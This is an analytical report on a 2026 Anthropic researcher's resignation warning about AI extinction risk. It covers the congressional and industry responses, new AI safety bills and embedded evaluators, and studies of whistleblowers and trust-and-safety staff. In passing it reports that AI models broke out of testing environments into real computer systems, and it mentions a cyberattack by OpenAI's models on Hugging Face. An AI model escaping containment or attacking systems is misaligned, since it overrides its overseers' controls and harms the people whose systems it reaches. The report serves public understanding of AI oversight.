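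Coxon wrote in his posts that people at the labs think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

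Coxon's accusation was milder in his interview with Axios than in his posts. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead. His testimony about motives is useful because he heard the conversations, but he didn't report a broken rule or a skipped test.

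Coxon appealed most directly to other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. His request was so general that it is hard to say what would count as meeting it, whereas Béjar had asked Meta for specific goals and a specific button.

### The colleagues who stayed

Coxon had been a pretraining researcher at Anthropic for only four months, but three safety researchers supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that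 more senior employees are more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger and Marks run some of the research meant to prevent the disaster Coxon described. When Hubinger says there is no plan, he is talking about his own field, which he knows much better than Coxon did. Both men also still worked for the company, so they had more to lose by speaking than someone who had just resigned, and nobody could call them former employees with a grievance.

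Their support was limited, though, to confirming what people at the labs believe. Hubinger did not repeat the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. His phrase "within the next decade" could also mean as late as 2036, while "the end of the decade" is about 2030. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, came closer on timing, writing that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

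The three colleagues' estimates are also not independent, because people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to choose jobs in AI safety and then talk mostly to one another. But a broader sample gave a similar answer. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about such an outcome resulting from people losing control of advanced AI. Since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording, so Hubinger's 10 percent calls for the same caution.

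### Why so many people noticed

Several people had left AI labs with similar warnings. Lichtenberg compares how often X users viewed some of their posts:

| Who left | From where | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, who had co-led work on controlling future AI | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, of the safeguards team | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
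| Jacob Coxon, of the pretraining team | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon got roughly 100 times as many views as Sharma, who had left Anthropic seven months earlier and had warned that "the world is in peril". Expertise doesn't explain the difference, since Sharma was the one who had worked on safety. The view counts don't show how many people each of them reached, because one person can account for several views.

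The comparison leaves out Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who also left in February and objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was a more ordinary one about business incentives, similar to those Facebook's critics had made for years. David Robinson resigned in October, when Congress had already left Washington for the midterm elections, so fewer legislators were around to react.

Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of Coxon's reach. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one poll said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. A public already angry with the industry was readier to believe the worst about it. There was also more direct evidence from that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart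 that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

A less flattering explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. True and false warnings can spread this way equally easily, so Coxon's 100 million views aren't evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

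### A warning without documents

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urged members of Congress to take the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Haugen and Béjar had both supplied internal research, but Coxon supplied nothing comparable. The companies therefore had no finding to explain and, unlike Meta with its chatbot standards, no written rule to withdraw.

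Documents mattered less for Coxon's central claim, because it was about what people believed and those people could confirm it themselves, as several did within a day. Documents mattered more for the accusation that a lab is behaving irresponsibly. Proving that would require evidence that managers had ignored a test result or gone ahead with a launch over a safety team's objection. Coxon offered no such evidence, and so ran less legal risk than staff who take files with them.

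In Congress, the most specific demands for information concerned a documented event, which is much easier to investigate than a fear because investigators can request logs. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and wanted answers by 1 October.

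The claim about private beliefs could still become legally important. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan notes that they would have to describe their risks in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. If senior people believed the danger was much greater than their company disclosed, investors might have a complaint. They would need documents to prove it, as Haugen's lawyers did.

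### What the sceptics said

A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" to Congress usually undermine their own credibility. The legislator gave no technical argument but still favoured a select committee on AI, partly so that it could "do that work for me". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted Congress to deal with the risks but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

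Critics also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were using frightening talk to exaggerate the power of their products and raise their valuations, and that the companies wanted rules only large incumbents could afford to follow. Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer about Anthropic, but his OpenAI equity complicates it slightly, though he had been harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's. The objection is stronger against colleagues who still worked for a company about to go public. Even so, it would be strange for them to tell investors "we have no plan for controlling this" if they didn't mean it.

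Some critics focused on how the announcement was prepared. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) said the story had become "a lot more complicated". Any help Coxon had might mean the resignation was less spontaneous, but it would not make his account of his colleagues' beliefs false, since they confirmed it themselves. People in his position also normally prepare, and Haugen had prepared extensively.

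### What was already under way

Some coverage gave Coxon credit for bills that predated his resignation. LaCasse writes that sources had told Semafor his resignation largely motivated the Senate's AI safety bill. In the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), Gold instead describes an "in-the-works" bill by Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and says that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

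By then the three senators were close to an agreement. Newsquawk, a market news service, summarised a report that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed it. The company wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic's lobbyists thus had an identifiable effect on the bill more than a month before Coxon did.

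In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. After collecting comments for seven weeks, they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors also narrowed the section that would override state laws.

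Calls for a slowdown predated Coxon too. In June Anthropic asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most capable models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan, who puts the number at more than 1,300, writes that the two companies took steps to pause training partly in response. Huamani reports only that they paused some evaluations while adding safeguards. If Nolan is right, the letter helped change internal practice, which Coxon has not clearly done. The change was limited, because on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

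On 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for every company.

### From September to December

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Link to Coxon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements | A day later, but OpenAI cites its own models and research |
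| 9–11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Mostly a direct response |
| By 11 September | Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a bipartisan select committee on AI | Part of the same response |
| 14–15 September | Details of the Senate draft become public | Work began before he resigned |
| 29 September | Senate talks stall; Cruz blocks a separate safety bill | None known |
| October | Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaks | None known |
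| 19 November | Senator John Hickenlooper suggests a select committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement | His letter doesn't name Coxon |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress put forward two new bills and a revised FRONTIER Act | Later in time |

Coxon's effect is clearest in the first few days. Reuters described the lawmakers' statements as a response to him and found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab staff. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch". Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty.

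Coxon's resignation did little to resolve the disagreements that had held up legislation in July. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Cruz had said the draft was meant to address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower concern than Coxon's fear of systems that nobody can control.

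Three weeks after the resignation, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the lack of agreement (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

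Timing had a lot to do with this. When Coxon posted, the House had only four days left in session before the election. Its Republican leaders used them to pass a data-centre bill that dealt with energy costs and would not have made any AI model safer. Senate Democrats blocked the bill because they thought it didn't go far enough, CBS News reported.

The select committee has better prospects. Some House Democrats worried that it would take work from existing committees, but most of the people who spoke to Solender expected wide support. Democrats won control of Congress in November. In a letter about the party's Senate leadership, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day. A select committee with the power to subpoena documents could obtain the evidence that Coxon's warning lacked, though creating one wouldn't itself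 change policy.

### The December bills

By 4 December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
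| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, without Obernolte |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

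The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Coxon's concerns. Under the bill, a government testing body could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, so the body could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle recursive self-improvement directly. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in this field.

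Without a sponsor who names Coxon as a reason for that clause, the evidence shows only that the bill came after his resignation. He may have influenced it, since he had made recursive self-improvement a subject that senators talked about, and three months is about the right interval for a bill that someone began to draft in September. But more than a thousand of his peers had asked for pacing in July, and so had Pachocki two days before him.

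The revised FRONTIER Act is a reason not to assume that more attention makes a bill more likely to become law. In July the bill had a Republican co-leader. By December Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.

### Anthropic's leaked draft and the outside evaluators

In October a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked, and the company promised to revise it. Anthropic gave up little by promising this, since a company's draft has no legal force unless Congress adopts it. Companies often circulate such drafts to allies and congressional offices, so the leak may not have come from an employee.

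On 15 October Anthropic announced a more substantial change in *An update on independent evaluators*. It had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

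These arrangements address the main weakness of Coxon's warning, which is that outsiders reading his posts could not check whether a lab was cutting corners. An evaluator who can see unreleased models and talk to the people building them may be able to. The evaluators could also give worried employees someone to talk to who doesn't report to their managers. However, the labs chose the evaluators and can presumably end their access.

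No good evidence shows that staff pressure produced either arrangement. Coxon's resignation and the July letter came first, but the letter asked for tools to control the pace of development, not for evaluators inside the labs. Other pressures are more likely explanations. The models' break-ins had damaged confidence in the companies' own testing, and the FRONTIER Act had proposed independent audits in July. According to LaCasse, California had also just passed a law to designate independent organisations to assess new models.

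Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, through a body called the SI Force, has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

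## What wider studies of whistleblowers and safety staff show

Jacob Coxon, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar all became publicly known, so their cases may not be typical. Researchers who study corporate fraud can avoid some of this bias by starting with a list of frauds and working out who exposed each one. Listing every harmful but legal product decision would be much harder, so the evidence on safety staff comes mostly from interviews.

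### How often employees expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only those against large American companies, then dropped weak cases, such as those that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed it, and it wasn't always the person who became famous. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

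Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. The 17 percent seems to leave out frauds that companies revealed themselves, since the 27 employee cases would be only 12.5 percent of all 216 frauds. Employees' true share may be higher, because a newspaper that appeared to find a fraud by itself may have had a secret tip from an employee.

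Ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud had a worse job a year later, compared with 12 percent of similar colleagues.

The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed. It can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet, so 17 percent is not the chance that an employee who sees fraud will report it.

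### Penalties with and without a whistleblower

Employees can also matter after an investigation has begun. Call, Martin and colleagues compared American cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that didn't in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018). They identified most of the whistleblowers from complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation claims from people who reported financial misconduct. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 22.5 percent of the 658 cases involved a whistleblower.

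ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives the main estimates:

| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

A few extreme cases can distort figures like these, and the researchers urge caution about their size. Employees may also be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds. The researchers adjusted for factors including the harm to innocent people, how far the misconduct had spread and how much the company cooperated, but they are unlikely to have measured everything that makes one fraud worse than another.

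In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the person complained to OSHA after the investigation had started. Whistleblowers may therefore often strengthen a case that regulators already have, as Béjar did for the states that had been investigating Meta since 2021. But the dates could exaggerate how often this happens, because people complain to OSHA after an employer has punished them, and some of the 135 may have tipped off a regulator much earlier. The researchers also couldn't see whether regulators used what each person knew, and they didn't study complaints that led to no enforcement action.

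### Rewards and the cost of reporting

The False Claims Act, a US law, lets private citizens sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. They adjusted for some differences between industries, but healthcare is unusual in many ways.

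Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) had a better test in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, because three appeals court decisions had made whistleblower lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the country and not in others. Using more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012, they estimated that the decisions led to 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, and slightly more suits ended in a settlement. The results did not support critics' fears that rewards would lead to baseless claims or fewer internal reports.

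According to the suits, most companies ignored the problem when employees raised it, and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. More than a third of the whistleblowers lost their jobs, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. These figures can't show how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

The long-term losses were smaller than the retaliation figures might suggest. Whistleblowers' incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues at the same company, even ten years after filing. The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so someone who lost a job but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. An AI lab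 employee may also have far more to lose than the people in this sample, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Reducing the financial cost of being fired also encourages people to report. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. Violations and penalties rose too, so the extra complaints weren't all frivolous. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially after states barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Because the rule protected both groups, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from protecting whistleblowers.

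The threat of a report may deter misconduct even if nobody files one. Chicago Booth, a business school, describes research by Lee which found that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. A history of famous whistleblowers would miss this effect because deterred fraud leaves nothing to report.

Dyck and colleagues found no visible effect from the legal protections that Congress gave employees in 2002, though their data ended only two years later. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know a regulator's whistleblowing programme exists, or doubt that the regulator will investigate. The new protections for AI lab staff could easily have the same problems.

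### Why fraud differs from a harmful design

Much of this research depends on fraud being illegal. If a hospital overcharges the government by $10 million, the government can claim triple damages, or $30 million. The employee who reported the fraud could receive $4.5 million to $9 million of that. An employee who shows that a legal ranking formula makes teenagers unhappy receives nothing, because the company owes no penalty.

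Fraud cases also go to agencies that can already punish the company, as in Call and colleagues' sample, but a lawful design may fall outside any such agency's authority. An employee who reports a harmful design often has to prove the harm first, whereas a false invoice leaves less room for argument.

Workplace safety is a closer comparison than fraud because it involves injuries instead of money, but employers have legal duties in both areas. Among the social media cases, the states' lawsuit against Meta comes closest to fraud, because deceiving the public about a design can be illegal even if the design is legal. The fraud studies are therefore a better guide to that lawsuit than to an engineer's chances of stopping a launch that breaks no law.

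### What safety staff say about their influence

According to Shulruff and Menking, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies about their work around the layoffs of 2022–23. Shulruff and Menking themselves conducted 47 interviews between June 2023 and July 2024, mostly with current or former managers or directors. Blackwell's 33 participants, who included academics and nonprofit staff as well as company employees, met in June and July 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

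Several of Blackwell's participants said metrics worked against them. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement". Facebook's change to angry reactions was an exception, but staff who expect every safety measure to reduce engagement may propose fewer of them. A data science manager at Twitter suggested arguing that less harm would keep users on the service for longer. The long experiments at Facebook and YouTube support that argument.

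A senior title doesn't guarantee influence either. Del Harvey, Twitter's former vice president for trust and safety, recalled that friends of Dick Costolo, then a top executive, had told him users needed only a mute button and not a block button. She thought it was "the dumbest idea", but Twitter launched the change anyway and reversed it after about six hours. Harvey could overrule her own staff, but in this case an executive's friends had more influence than she did. She and a Meta researcher said the things that get priority in moderation include problems encountered by executives' friends.

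Disabato also described requests from foreign governments to remove supposedly fake accounts that had criticised them. Staff could see when an account wasn't fake, but executives sometimes told them to remove it anyway to appease the government. These staff had the relevant expertise and carried out the decisions, but had no power to refuse them.

Staff turnover makes it harder to keep a proposal under consideration. A former Meta researcher told Blackwell that many people lasted no more than a year on some of Facebook's safety teams. Facebook took longer than that to adopt the proposal on angry reactions, so some members of such a team could leave before the company acted on their proposal.

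Staff who review AI products for fairness and accountability face similar limits. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Rakova and colleagues (2021), who found that these staff's influence depended on their organisation's support. Several companies closed or sharply reduced such teams in 2022 and 2023. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, concludes that trust and safety staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs meaningfully.

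Jackson (2025) argues in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* that staff lost influence when the job market for tech workers weakened. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump "I have a staff problem" when employees wanted Facebook to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later many of those employees had lost their jobs. One person Moran and colleagues interviewed suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Another thought advertisers would still insist on a safety team, because a brand like Coca-Cola wouldn't advertise beside a white supremacist post.

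Jackson doubts that advertisers will protect these teams. He cites signs that advertisers were returning to X, and Meta's record share price after it loosened its hate speech rules. The share price is weak evidence, since investors were also excited about AI. The argument about the job market is more convincing, because an employee the company badly wants to keep can credibly threaten to leave.

Interviews are good evidence of how it feels to lose an argument inside a company, but employees often don't know why an executive decided against them. The choice of participants matters too. Blackwell first approached people she already knew, partly to protect them. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees still worked in the tech sector, so they heard little from people who had left it. More interviews don't necessarily settle a question. Denyer Willis spoke to 64 professionals and disagrees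 with Shulruff and Menking about whom these staff protect.

### Why staff stay quiet

Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports conversations at TrustCon, the profession's annual conference. Workers said they already received threats for doing their jobs and feared for their safety. They worried about being fired if they spoke out, and had expected little from their companies. One person in the field said the point of the industry is that "nobody is supposed to see you".

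Some readers thought Platformer had been unfair to trust and safety workers. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, a former employee of a big platform called the people at the conference "cogs" who can't always push for change loudly. Others said critics should blame the executives who made the decisions, not their subordinates. That is a reasonable view about blame, but it doesn't help a worried employee decide what to do.

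Black trust and safety workers told the writer of Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* about harrowing experiences they had never shared before. When the writer asked why they were talking now, they answered, "No one has ever asked." The article tells six people's stories and doesn't claim that they represent the profession.

Immigration rules make speaking out riskier for some staff. Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* describes US restrictions on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers whose work the Trump administration regards as censorship. A foreign employee might reasonably hesitate to draw attention to a career in content moderation, even if their employer would tolerate public criticism.

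Layoffs can silence people who still have jobs. An organiser interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) said that after two rounds of cuts, workers feared "their name would be added to the next list". Another said their company shut down its internal Slack, a workplace chat service, for several weeks after discovering union activity. This made it hard to find out who still worked there. Some organisers believed their companies had laid them off in retaliation, but interviews alone can't establish that.

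People with more experience may find it easier to speak openly. Blackwell's named participants had worked in moderation for a median of eight years, compared with five for those who stayed anonymous. The most frightened employees probably don't answer interview requests, so these accounts are likely to understate the fear.
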